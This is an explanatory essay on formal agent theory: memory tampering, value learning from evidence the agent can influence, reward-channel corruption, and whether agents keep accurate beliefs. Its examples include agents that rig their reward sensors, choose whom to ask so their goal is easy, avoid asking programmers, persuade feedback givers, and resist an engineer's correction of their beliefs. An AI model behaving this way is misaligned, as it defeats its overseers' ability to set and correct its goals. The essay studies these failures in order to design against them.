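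Orseau and Ring argue that the knowledge-seeking agent is harder to fool. If its actions became predictable, it would never try some actions, and so could never distinguish two environments that differed only in their responses to those actions. But this agent eventually learns to tell such environments apart, so its actions cannot stay predictable. An environment could therefore fool it only a finite number of times. They note that a full proof would also have to rule out any simple way of turning a genuine history into a convincing fake without predicting the agent's actions.

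Encrypting the memory does not solve the problem in general, because some environments give the agent no means of changing what they write there.

An unreliable memory can also make it worthwhile to act at random. Suppose an agent has two buttons, and the environment resets its memory to the same state after every press that brings no reward. From the third step on, the environment gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses a different button from the one it pressed at the second step. An agent that always responds to the same memory in the same way will press the same button forever and get no reward, while one that tosses a coin will get an average reward of 0.5 per step. Orseau and Ring prove that in such an environment no deterministic agent, however intelligent, can match one that acts at random.

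These results also show that the diagram of the alterable memory assumes the agent understands how its actions affect what it will remember. An agent that takes its memory at face value does not consider this, so it might press a button without expecting it to erase its records. It has no incentive to tamper, but like the ignorant agent that could rewrite its own utility function, it also has no reason to be careful.

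Orseau and Ring therefore try to design an agent that knows its memory may be false. The agent cannot be sure what it has done or even how many steps have passed. To choose an action, it must predict what it will do after its memory changes again. Its future self will also have to work out how it reached that memory by considering everything it might have done before, so the reasoning never ends.

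They break the regress by treating every possible sequence of past actions as equally likely. The probability of finding a memory m is then

P(m) = Σ w(q) · γₜ / (Γ · nᵗ)

The sum runs over every environment q, every step t and every sequence of t actions after which q would have written m. Here w(q) is the prior probability of q, n is the number of actions available at each step, γₜ is the weight given to step t, and Γ is the total of those weights.

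For example, suppose an agent has two possible actions, 0 and 1, and finds the memory "1, 1, 1". One possible environment accurately records all the agent's actions, and a second writes "1, 1, 1" at every step, whatever the agent does. The agent gives both the same prior and weights the steps 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The first environment produces this memory only at the third step, which has a weight of 1/8, and after only one of the eight possible sequences of three actions, so it contributes 1/64 of its prior. The second produces the memory at every step, so it contributes all of its prior. The agent concludes that its memory is 64 times as likely to come from the second environment as from the first.

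The ratio depends on the weights. If the agent knew that no more than four steps had passed and weighted them equally, the ratio would be 32. The agent needs some weighting because it has to spread its probability over an unlimited number of steps, and Orseau and Ring suspect that there may be no single correct one. Two agents with the same memory and the same prior over environments could therefore disagree about how much to trust their memories.

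## Agents that learn their goal from evidence they can influence

The agents described so far started with a utility or reward function already written for them. Designers may be unable to write one for a goal such as "keep the house clean", so they might have the agent learn its goal from people's answers, ratings or behaviour. If the agent can influence this evidence, it may steer the evidence towards a goal that is easy to achieve.

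### Learning what to value

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed an agent that learns which utility function it should maximise. The agent gives a probability to each of many possible utility functions and revises these probabilities as it acts and observes. LessWrong's *Value learning* presents this agent as Dewey's alternative to simple reinforcement learning.

*Value learners & wireheading*, an online post, describes how such an agent chooses an action *a*. It considers every possible future history h and scores it using the probabilities it would then give to each utility function u:

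V(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) · Σᵤ P(u | h) · u(h)

The post's example is a drone that delivers a sandwich to a customer's home or workplace, depending on where the customer is. Suppose the drone assigns each location a probability of 0.5. It can always reach the workplace, but it gets through the gate at the customer's home only half the time. If it finds out where the customer is and goes there, its expected score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

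Now suppose the drone's learning rule accepts any message from the customer's phone, and the drone can send messages from that phone. It can send "I'm at work", fly to the workplace and score 1, even if the customer is waiting at home.

This drone has changed which delivery counts as a success, though it still knows where the sandwich is and has not faked the delivery. A state-based goal does not prevent this, because the drone is still scoring states of the world, using a goal that it chose for its own convenience.

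### Cake or death

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes an agent that does not know whether it should bake cakes or kill people and gives each goal a probability of 0.5. Each cake is worth 1 under the first goal, and each death is worth 1 under the second. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which goal is right before it acts.

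If the agent does not ask, its best option is to cause three deaths, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will bake one cake or cause three deaths depending on the answer, so asking should be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. But if the agent scores its later actions by its present, undecided goal, it counts each outcome at half its value. Asking is then worth only 1, which is less than 1.5, so the agent does not ask.

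This is present evaluation, which stopped the realistic agent from rewriting its utility function. It can also stop an agent that is still learning its goal from learning any further. Armstrong warns that designers can easily make this mistake without noticing, and criticises Dewey's paper for partly mixing the faulty calculation with the correct one.

An agent avoids this mistake if it scores its later actions by the goal it will have when it takes them, but it may still refuse to ask the programmers. Suppose it can predict that they will answer "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, which is worth 1. If it does not ask, it stays undecided and can still get 1.5 from three deaths. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would be keen to ask, and would give up some utility to have somebody confirm that cake was right.

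Armstrong's remedy is "conservation of expected ethics", which requires that, whatever the agent does, the probability it expects on average to give each goal afterwards equals the probability it gives that goal now. Asking can still move the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as long as the agent considers both answers equally likely. If it already knows the answer will be "cake", it must already be certain that cake is right, so it gains nothing by not asking.

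He then shows that this is not enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. While undecided, it plans to do whatever is easier, which gives an expected utility of 1.5. If it expects the programmers to tell it that the harder option is right, asking gives an expected utility of only 1, so it avoids asking. The average probability of "cake" stays at 0.5 whether or not it asks, because the answer favours neither cake nor death.

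Armstrong therefore strengthens the rule so that it must hold given any fact, such as "cake is easier". The agent then already knows that if cake is easier, death is right, whether or not it asks. Armstrong does not know how to build such an agent, and he thinks the condition may be too strong to be useful.

He also proposes an agent that changes its goal when its programmers send a signal, and receives compensation for doing so. When it switches from utility function u to v, its utility becomes

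v − E(v) + E(u)

where E is the expected value of each function at the time of the switch. An agent that expects 10 from its old goal and 4 from its new one will expect 4 − 4 + 10 = 10 after switching. It has no reason to block the signal or provoke it. But this agent also ignores what it will want later, so it would sacrifice anything it will value tomorrow for a tiny gain today. It may not bother to maintain the mechanism that updates its goal, either.

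An agent may sometimes benefit from changing its values. London and Mohseni (2025) point out that the most compelling arguments for maximising expected utility assume that an agent's values are stable. They find that in bargaining problems, agents that refine their values do better, individually and collectively, than agents that naively maximise expected utility. Like the AI that makes itself keep its promise to Alice, these agents benefit from changing their values when they deal with others. But this benefit does not give an agent a reason to learn the values its designers intended.

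### Using reward as evidence

In their 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter propose value reinforcement learning, in which the agent uses its rewards as evidence about its goal. They describe the process in four parts, which a chess player can illustrate:

- The true utility function, u*, gives the real value of each state s. The agent does not know this function.
- The inner reward, u*(s), is the reward that an honest judge gives after seeing the state.
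- The self-delusion function, dₛ, represents what the agent's sensor does to that reward, like the function d in Ring and Orseau's delusion box.
- The observed reward, r = dₛ(u*(s)), is what the agent receives.

Suppose the agent assigns probability 2/3 to the goal of winning and 1/3 to the goal of losing. A loss is worth −1 under the first goal and 1 under the second, and a neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent can keep the position neutral or lose, and it can also fix its sensor at 1.

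If the agent loses with a working sensor, its expected utility is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it would do better to stay neutral. If it rigs the sensor to report a reward of 1 and then loses, it takes that reward at face value and concludes that its goal was to lose, since a loss is worth 1 only under that goal. The agent therefore values this plan at 1 and chooses it. Everitt and Hutter prove that without a further constraint, a value reinforcement learner values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser would.

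Their constraint compares two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will observe reward r in state s, allowing for any tampering. C(r | s) is the probability that its beliefs about its goal give to the same reward from an honest judge. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward and every state that the action might lead to. If the agent fixes the sensor and loses, B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, but C gives it only 1/3. The constraint therefore rules out this plan.

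It follows that no permitted action can shift the agent's expected belief about its goal:

Σᵣ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = C(u)

With a working sensor, a loss has a 1/3 chance of convincing the agent that it should lose and a 2/3 chance of convincing it that it should win. Its average belief in the goal of losing therefore stays at 1/3. The value of a permitted action then reduces to

V(a) = Σₛ,ᵤ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

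The observed reward no longer appears in the agent's objective, so the agent cannot gain by changing it. But the agent still learns, because the reward it actually receives can change its beliefs.

Designers might try to build an agent that maximises this last expression directly. If C(u) never changed, the agent would never learn. If the designers updated C(u) after each reward, the agent's goal would change slightly at each step, and the agent would try to avoid learning in order to keep its current goal.

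The constraint does not require designers to list the actions that count as tampering, or to read the sensor's condition from the agent's internal state. But B and C must agree whenever the sensor works. Everitt and Hutter suggest calculating C from B using a few states where designers are sure the agent has not tampered. In a small simulation with ten possible goals and seven reward levels, two well-chosen states were enough. An ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor showed the maximum reward. Under most settings, the constraint limited the value reinforcement learner to states in which the sensor worked.

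The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and extending it to a sequence of actions is still an open problem. The constraint can also permit tampering that looks harmless. In the neutral position, the agent would predict a reward of 0 under either goal, so it could fix its sensor at 0 without violating the constraint. Everitt and Hutter assume that the agent will not tamper without an incentive, since tampering usually takes deliberate effort.

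If the agent's list of possible goals includes "make the observed reward high", every reward it receives will be consistent with that goal, and the agent may tamper to achieve it.

### Rigging the answer

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn a reward function while trying to maximise it. Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Becoming a banker is easier, so the child gets a reward of 10 for doing so if that is the goal, but only 1 for becoming a doctor if that is the goal.

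If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask, so the learning process is riggable. In an unriggable process, the agent's expected reward function is the same whatever policy it follows. The expected reward function is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by how probable each will be once the agent has finished learning.

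An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. The environment μ determines how probable each reward function R is, and the agent's history h matters only as evidence about which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

If the parents always agree, the process can be uninfluenceable, because asking either one only reveals a fact that was already settled.

Now suppose each parent is equally likely to answer "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The child has an even chance of either goal whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. But the environment alone does not determine the goal. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child will become certain that its goal is banking if it asks her and medicine if it asks him, and these conclusions cannot both be facts about the same environment.

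Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be manipulated. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as white or black, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse this goal so that it wants its opponent to win. White and black each still have a 0.5 chance of being the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by reversing the goal, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. As in the case where the programmers favour the harder option, the agent changes how its goal relates to what is easy without changing the average.

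Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every complete history, though the counterpart's reward functions may look strange. For the parents who answer independently, one counterpart uses 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's when both would say "banker", and an equal mixture of the two rewards when they disagree. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", these two cases are equally likely, and their average is the banker's reward.

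The two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour, so the chess player would still reverse its goal under the equivalent uninfluenceable process. Designers also have to make sure that the right facts determine the goal.

A riggable process can make an agent accept a certain loss. Suppose the child loses 1 point of reward for asking the mother, whichever career is right. If the child knows how each parent will answer, it still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Asking her gives a lower reward under both reward functions, but it makes the child learn the easier one. An agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than another under every reward function it might learn.

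The paper suggests making a process uninfluenceable by basing the goal on what would have happened under a fixed policy. For example, designers could tell an agent to maximise the reward function they would have written and put in an envelope if they had never turned it on. The agent could put its own message in the envelope, but that would not be evidence about what the designers would have written.

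The researchers tested this idea in a small grid. Money lay one square from the agent's starting point and a stethoscope one square away in the other direction, and each step lowered the score by 0.1. The standard agent adopted the answer of the first parent it visited and stayed undecided if it visited neither. The counterfactual agent's goal was whatever the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her. The table gives the average score of each agent's best policy, judged by the mother's answer.

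| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Score it expects | True score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Visits neither and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and equally likely | Visits the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard agent wastes four steps on a question whose answer it can already predict, because its goal changes only when it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids the question for the same reason. When the parents always agree, both agents visit the father and score 5.2.

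### When the reward channel is corrupt

Everitt and Hutter's chess player has a sensor that works unless the player tampers with it, but some sensors fail without tampering. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical house robot that gets the maximum reward in the shower because the water short-circuits its reward sensor. In the paper's model, a corrupt reward Markov decision process, each state has a true reward and a corruption function that turns it into the reward the agent observes. The paper measures performance by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent gets than the best policy for its environment would.

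"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if any true reward function and any form of corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. For example, a robot might avoid the shower because the reward there could be corrupt, and bake cakes instead, but the reward for baking might be the corrupt one. The robot cannot determine which reward to trust from the observed rewards alone.

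An agent that uses its observed reward only to estimate the true reward can still do almost as badly as an ordinary reward-maximiser, even in environments the paper describes with only a few corrupt states, plenty of true reward and no traps. The agent eventually settles on the observed value that it considers the best sign of true reward, and that value may come from a corrupt state.

An ordinary reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if a corrupt state gives a falsely high reward, the agent has no other evidence to check it against. With decoupled feedback, the agent can also learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state. For example, a robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower.

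Suppose a robot visits two rooms, a shower and a kitchen. Each has a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one room is corrupt. The robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. If each room reports only its own reward, the true rewards (shower first) could be (1, 0), (0, 0) or (1, 1). If both rooms report both rewards and agree on (1, 0), those must be the true rewards, because at least one of the rooms is not corrupt.

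If reports about a state's reward disagree, the agent needs more of them. Everitt and colleagues prove that when at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward if more than 2q states provide reports of it, because most of those reports will be correct. A report from one state known to be safe is also enough. If either condition holds for every state, and the agent can travel between any two states, its average regret per step falls to zero in the long run.

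Without the limit on corruption, the agent cannot tell a world with no corrupt states from one in which every state gives the same false report, and the impossibility result applies again. A plan that fooled every camera in the SmartVault would create this problem, however many cameras there were.

Everitt and colleagues think that stories about human life and human evaluations of a robot's behaviour could both realistically meet their conditions. Stories can describe almost any state, and people can evaluate the robot's behaviour after it has returned to a safe laboratory. Learning by watching a person act is less reliable, because the person's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. In one of their examples, the agent misreads a person's actions in one of two states, and all its evidence about which state the person prefers comes from that state. The agent wrongly concludes that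 the person wants to stay there.

Where cross-checking is impossible, the agent can choose at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of always picking the highest. This is called quantilisation. If a fraction c of states is corrupt and enough states have high true reward, the right threshold limits the average regret to

1 − (1 − √c)²

which is about 0.06 when one state in a thousand is corrupt. In a test on a 25-square grid with one corrupt square, a standard learning agent observed an average reward of 0.92 but earned only 0.01 in true reward. Quantilising agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77 on average, though their results varied widely from run to run.

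### What each design assumes

The designs protect against different failures, so none is simply the best.

| Design | What stops the agent from steering the evidence | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation of expected ethics | No action changes the expected probability of a goal, given any fact | Beliefs that meet this condition, which nobody knows how to construct in general |
| Compensation for changes of goal | The agent expects the same utility with or without the change | Designers who accept that the agent will ignore its later goals |
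| Constrained value reinforcement learning | The agent avoids actions whose predicted rewards do not match its beliefs about its goal | A suitable list of goals, some states known to be free of tampering, and a single action |
| Counterfactual learning | The goal depends on what would have happened under a fixed policy | A clear definition of that policy and of the evidence it would produce |
| Decoupled feedback | Other states provide a check on each reward | A safe source or an honest majority for every state |
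| Quantilisation | Nothing, but the agent does not always pick the highest observed reward | Many more good states than corrupt ones |

Decoupled feedback requires the least knowledge of the agent's internal beliefs, so it is easier to apply to a trained system. But it protects better against faulty sensors than against an agent that can persuade the people who give the feedback. Such an agent may corrupt their reports about many states at once, and those reports could then no longer be used to check one another.

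Counterfactual learning removes the agent's influence over its goal, but designers have to choose the learning method in advance. They also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" in the agent's world model, a version of the matching problem that Hibbard left open. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to correct their mistakes later may therefore have to leave the agent some influence over the corrections.

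## Whether the argument for keeping goals extends to keeping beliefs accurate

A planning agent usually keeps its goal because a later self with a different goal would do less to achieve the present one. A later self with false beliefs would often do less to achieve it too, so the agent seems to have the same reason to keep its beliefs accurate. The argument does extend to beliefs, but with more exceptions, and it gives the agent more reason to preserve the way it forms beliefs than the beliefs themselves.

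### Why most goals favour accurate beliefs

Suppose an agent runs a van that sells either umbrellas or ice cream. Each morning it loads one or the other, and it earns 1 if the load suits the weather and 0 otherwise. Its only goal is to earn as much as possible, but it will earn more if it can predict rain. Accurate beliefs would also help agents with other goals, such as reaching an address by six, keeping plants alive or winning at chess. An agent with almost any goal about the world therefore has some reason to maintain its sensors, keep its records and resist damage to its world model.

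This reason applies only to beliefs the agent will use. The van's agent needs to be right about tomorrow's weather, but a mistake about the depth of the Pacific does it no harm. If it could save memory by deleting everything it knows about oceans, it would have a reason to do so.

### How beliefs differ from goals

An agent can judge a new goal only by its present goal. A paperclip maximiser could study the world forever without finding evidence that thumbtacks matter more. Beliefs are different because observations can be evidence against them.

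This difference disappears if the agent only looks forward. Suppose the van's agent has a model that gives its supplier a 0.6 chance of delivering on time, and a rival model gives 0.9. One way to measure a forecast is by its squared error, the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 for a delivery on time and 0 for a late one. If the true chance is 0.6, as the agent believes, the expected errors of the two forecasts are

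Forecast of 0.6: 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24

Forecast of 0.9: 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33

The agent's own forecast looks better, but an agent that started with the rival model would prefer that one by the same method. The table also shows how well each model fits past data, measured by the probability it gives to the supplier's last ten deliveries. The first nine were on time and the tenth was late.

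| Model | Expected error if the true chance is 0.6 | Expected error if the true chance is 0.9 | Probability of the last ten deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on time | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.004 |
| 0.9 on time | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.039 |

The rival model makes the record almost ten times as probable. Hibbard's rule for choosing models halves a program's prior for every extra bit of length, so the agent should switch unless the rival program is at least four bits longer.

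*Model-based Utility Functions* proves that Hibbard's agent never changes its policy, but the agent can still improve its predictions. It revises its model from its history as part of its normal operation, so improving the model does not count as self-modification.

An agent therefore has little reason to defend its present opinions against evidence. If an engineer wants to raise its probability for the supplier from 0.6 to 0.9 without giving a reason, the agent should expect the change to make its plans worse, but it should welcome the change if the engineer shows it ten delivery receipts. The agent should protect the rule it uses to revise its beliefs. For a Bayesian agent, this rule is conditionalisation, which means that after learning E, the agent's new probability for any claim is its old probability for that claim given E.

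### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why a gambler should prefer a probability based on more evidence. A horse might have one chance of winning given only that a champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything the gambler knows about the race. According to the theory Ayer was criticising, each figure is correct relative to its own evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a proof that *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs. He proved that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to lose by making a free observation before it decides, and that it expects to gain if the result could change its choice for the better.

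Suppose the van's agent gives rain a probability of 0.6. Without more information, it loads umbrellas and expects to earn 0.6. It can also read a free forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether or not it rains. The table shows how much each combination of load and forecast adds to its expected earnings.

| Load | Forecast of rain | Forecast of dry weather | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.60 |
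| Ice cream | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Better load for each forecast | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

An agent that ignores the forecast has to pick one row and accept its total. An agent that reads it can take the larger number in each column. This can never give less than the best single row, because the agent is free to choose the same row in both columns. Good's proof makes the same comparison for any number of acts and results:

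Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

where f(j, k) is the number in the row for act j and the column for result k.

If the forecast were right only 55% of the time, the agent would do best to load umbrellas regardless of the forecast, and would still expect 0.6. With this prior, the forecast has to be right more than 60% of the time to be useful.

The table also shows why the agent should protect its way of updating. It could respond to the forecast in four ways: always loading umbrellas earns 0.6 on average, always loading ice cream earns 0.4, following the forecast earns 0.8, and doing the opposite earns 0.2. Conditionalisation leads the agent to follow the forecast. If the agent could rewrite its code to treat every forecast as "rain", it would calculate in advance that the change would lower its average from 0.8 to 0.6. The agent is again using present evaluation, here to judge a rule for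 learning.

Good's argument also applies to memory. He treated the evidence an agent already has as a record, and consulting the record as another observation. If consulting it takes practically no resources, the agent should keep consulting it until it has used all its evidence. The greenhouse agent had the same reason to keep its memory accurate.

Torsell traces the result to work earlier than Good's. Frank Ramsey proved a version in an unpublished note, which Brian Skyrms found in the Ramsey archives in Cambridge in 1986. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson gave two closely related arguments in 1931. In one of her examples, a playing card lies face down. The chance that it is a face card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13, but a mark on the back may show that it belongs to a group in which only 1/5 of the cards are face cards.

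Evidence is often less clear than a printed forecast. The agent might glimpse a sign in poor light and become only 90% sure of what was on it. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's result to agents that learn from such uncertain evidence.

However, Good's proof takes for granted that the agent is certain it will update correctly. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that an agent without this certainty can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information. Suppose the van's agent suspects that it has a fault that would make it do the opposite of what the forecast recommends. If the probability of the fault is q, reading the forecast is worth

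0.8 × (1 − q) + 0.2 × q

When q is more than 1/3, this is less than 0.6, so the agent would do better not to look. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye notes that the usual principle also fails under non-classical decision theories and under evidence externalism, roughly the view that an agent cannot always tell what its evidence is. Ye defends a replacement that also compares more and less informative free evidence.

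### What an agent can expect from honest inquiry

A Bayesian agent cannot expect honest inquiry to move its beliefs in a direction it has chosen. The van's agent expects a forecast of rain with probability 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56. That forecast would raise its probability of rain to 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86. A forecast of dry weather has a probability of 0.44 and would lower it to 0.12/0.44, or about 0.27. The average is

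0.56 × 0.86 + 0.44 × 0.27 ≈ 0.6

which is where the agent started. In general,

P(H) = Σₖ P(H | Eₖ) · P(Eₖ)

for any hypothesis H and any set of possible results Eₖ, exactly one of which will occur. This identity is a step in Good's proof as *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* sets it out, and writers on rationality call it conservation of expected evidence. If the agent expected an investigation to raise its probability of rain to 0.7 on average, it should already give rain a probability of 0.7.

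An agent that wants to become more confident of rain therefore has to do something other than learn, such as skipping forecasts of dry weather, deleting them afterwards or editing the probability directly. The proposals of Armstrong and of Everitt and Hutter for agents that learn their goals turn this into a constraint by ruling out actions that would shift the agent's expected belief about its goal.

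An agent can expect to become more certain without violating the identity. Before reading the forecast, the agent gives the likelier weather a probability of 0.6. Afterwards, it gives whichever weather then seems likelier a probability of 0.8 on average, though it can't tell in advance which weather that will be.

An agent can also choose its evidence in a biased way and still update honestly. Suppose an agent starts with a 0.6 probability of rain and is paid whenever its probability is above 0.7. It can consult a lenient forecaster who predicts rain before every wet day and half of the dry ones, and so predicts rain with probability 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. A forecast of rain raises the agent's probability to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and any other forecast lowers it to 0. The average is still 0.6, so a check on the agent's average belief would find nothing wrong. But the agent has a 0.8 chance of being paid,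 compared with 0.56 if it uses the ordinary forecast and 0.6 with a perfect one.

### When false beliefs pay

Good's theorem assumes that learning affects the outcome only through the agent's later choices. If the agent's beliefs affect the outcome in some other way, it may do better with false ones, even as judged by its present beliefs.

Other people may be able to read them. Suppose an umbrella maker inspects the van agent's world model each morning and pays 0.3 if the agent is certain that it will rain. An agent that reads the forecast is never certain, so it gets no bonus and expects 0.8. If it instead fixes its belief in rain at 1, it will always load umbrellas. It will be right with probability 0.6 and collect the bonus every time:

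0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9

The agent calculates this figure using its current, accurate belief that the chance of rain is 0.6, so it is not deceived about how much it will earn. Any bonus above 0.2 would persuade it.

The agent gains from the false belief only because the umbrella maker sees the belief itself. If the umbrella maker relied on a written report, the agent could write "certain" and still follow the forecast, which would be worth 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. A perfect forecast would also change the result, because the agent would load the right stock every day and be certain of rain only on the 60% of days when it rains, which is worth 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 1.18.

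In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, people's predictions about an agent have a similar effect. A psychologist predicts which of two boxes a person would take with no evidence about the contents, and puts $1 in that box. Somebody then offers the person a note saying which box has the money, and the person thinks it is 90% likely to be right. If they read it, they will follow it and get $0.90 on average. If they ignore it and choose as the psychologist expected, they get $1. Ignoring the note is therefore better under causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about. The psychologist has prepared for a person who has not read the note, though nobody in this case inspects the person's beliefs.

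A belief can also help make itself true. Suppose a respected forecaster says a bank has a 0.9 chance of failing, and enough depositors withdraw their money to make that the true chance. If the forecaster had said 0.1, most depositors would have left their money in the bank, and the chance would have been 0.1. Either forecast would be accurate, so a forecaster that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer one, but a forecaster that also wants the bank to survive has a reason to choose 0.1.

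Sometimes a belief improves the odds without making itself fully true. Suppose a robot slows down before a jump in proportion to its doubts. If it gives itself a 0.7 chance of clearing a gap, it slows down enough to make that figure correct. If it is certain of success, it runs at full speed and clears the gap nine times out of ten. Its certainty is unjustified but useful, because it raises the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.9. However, a robot that could simply decide to run at full speed would not need the false belief.

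The agent's goal may concern its own mind. In another case from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader chooses between a crime novel and a biography, and can first read a plot summary that names the villain. Suppose the novel is worth 1 to the reader unspoiled and 0.3 spoiled, and the biography is worth 0.7. A reader who looks at the summary will choose the biography and get 0.7 instead of 1. The summary is true, but it removes the suspense the reader wanted. The self-driving car that scored its own later confidence is a more extreme case, because it would gain from false beliefs.

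Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the common view that apparent exceptions to Good's principle are merely cases where learning has a hidden cost. The spoiled suspense fits this view, and so does the umbrella maker's bonus if the agent counts losing it as a cost of reading the forecast. Treating the exceptions this way saves the principle but makes it less useful for predicting behaviour, because designers would need to know every such cost before they could conclude that an agent would protect its beliefs.

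### When accuracy is worth little to the agent

An agent may also let its beliefs become inaccurate without wanting any particular false belief. The 80% forecast raises the van agent's expected earnings by 0.2, so the agent should pay no more than that for it. Storing and updating a detailed world model also takes memory and computing time, and an agent may reasonably prefer a cruder model if the resources it saves are worth more to it than the accuracy it loses.

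Accurate beliefs are useless to an agent whose remaining decisions do not depend on them. Once the van has left with its load, another forecast has no effect on that day's sales. Accuracy is also useless to an agent that is about to shut down for good, or to one that has built a successor to make all its later decisions and has nothing left to tell that successor. Such an agent has no reason to corrupt its beliefs or to prevent somebody else from corrupting them.

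Good's theorem also depends on the agent's prior, because the agent uses its own probabilities to calculate what information is worth. Suppose the van's agent gives rain a probability of 0.999 during a dry season in which it rains one day in ten. A forecast of dry weather lowers its probability of rain only to about 0.996, so it loads umbrellas anyway. It therefore considers the forecast worthless, but following it would make the agent right on 80% of days instead of 10%.

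The agent could recover if it saw enough evidence. Five independent forecasts of dry weather for the same day would bring its probability of rain just below 0.5, because each one divides the odds by four and 4⁵ is 1,024. But the agent expects five forecasts to raise its earnings by less than 0.00001, so it wouldn't pay even a tiny fee for them. If its prior probability of rain were exactly 1, no evidence could change it.

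Such an agent would also resist correction. If an engineer offered to reset its probability of rain to 0.1, the agent would predict, using its current beliefs, that the reset would lead it to load ice cream and earn 0.001 per day instead of 0.999.

In Hosiasson's first argument, the bettor's probabilities equal the real frequencies of events, and she concludes that more evidence never reduces the bettor's actual winnings. In her second, she drops the assumption about frequencies and concludes only that more evidence never reduces the winnings the bettor expects. An agent's reasons for protecting its beliefs come from the second argument, but designers want the guarantee about actual results that the first provides.

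### Whether beliefs need separate protection

A designer could rely on the agent's goal to give it a reason to keep its beliefs accurate. The designer could instead build a separate component that learns to predict the world, train it only on prediction accuracy, and prevent the rest of the agent from altering it. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, has questioned whether an agent should need such a protected component, and other researchers have defended the separation.

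Demski objects that a system with one part maximising utility and another maximising accuracy is really two agents with different aims. In the umbrella maker's case, fixing the belief in rain raises the whole agent's expected earnings from 0.8 to 0.9 but makes the predictive part less accurate. An agent designing its own successor would have a reason to leave out the protection, so Demski suspects that an agent that needs it would not choose to build successors like itself.

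One reply is that changes an agent makes to its beliefs to serve its goal may not last. Suppose the agent sets the component's probability of rain to 1. The next dry day produces a large prediction error, and training lowers the probability again. The agent would have to keep repeating the edit, and further training might produce a way around it. A defender of the separation would train beliefs only to reduce prediction error and use the goal only to choose among accurate options, as with the forecaster's two accurate figures for the bank.

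Demski argues that accuracy is harder to isolate than this suggests. A component can improve its predictions by learning about the world or by making the world easier to predict. Designers could rule out the second method by having the training process ignore the effects of the component's predictions. But the component would then not account for whether its forecast might start a bank run, and a widely trusted system could settle on a harmful forecast by accident. Demski concludes that even a system built only to predict makes some decisions. He would have it tell its users when more than one forecast could be self-fulfilling, and leave important choices to people.

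They also disagree about whether a component trained only for accuracy could acquire goals. If the component can represent a wide enough range of programs, one of them might be a planner that uses its predictions to influence events, and training would not remove a planner that predicted well. Designers could restrict the component to something like a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities. This would leave less room for a hidden planner, but it would work only if such a simple component could still model the world well enough.

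The two parts may be impossible to separate in some agents. An agent that cannot settle on one probability might keep a range of possible environments and plan for the worst of them. In some formal models of this kind, the correct way to update depends on the agent's utility function, so a component without access to the goal could not update correctly. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not generalise to agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision theories for imprecision.

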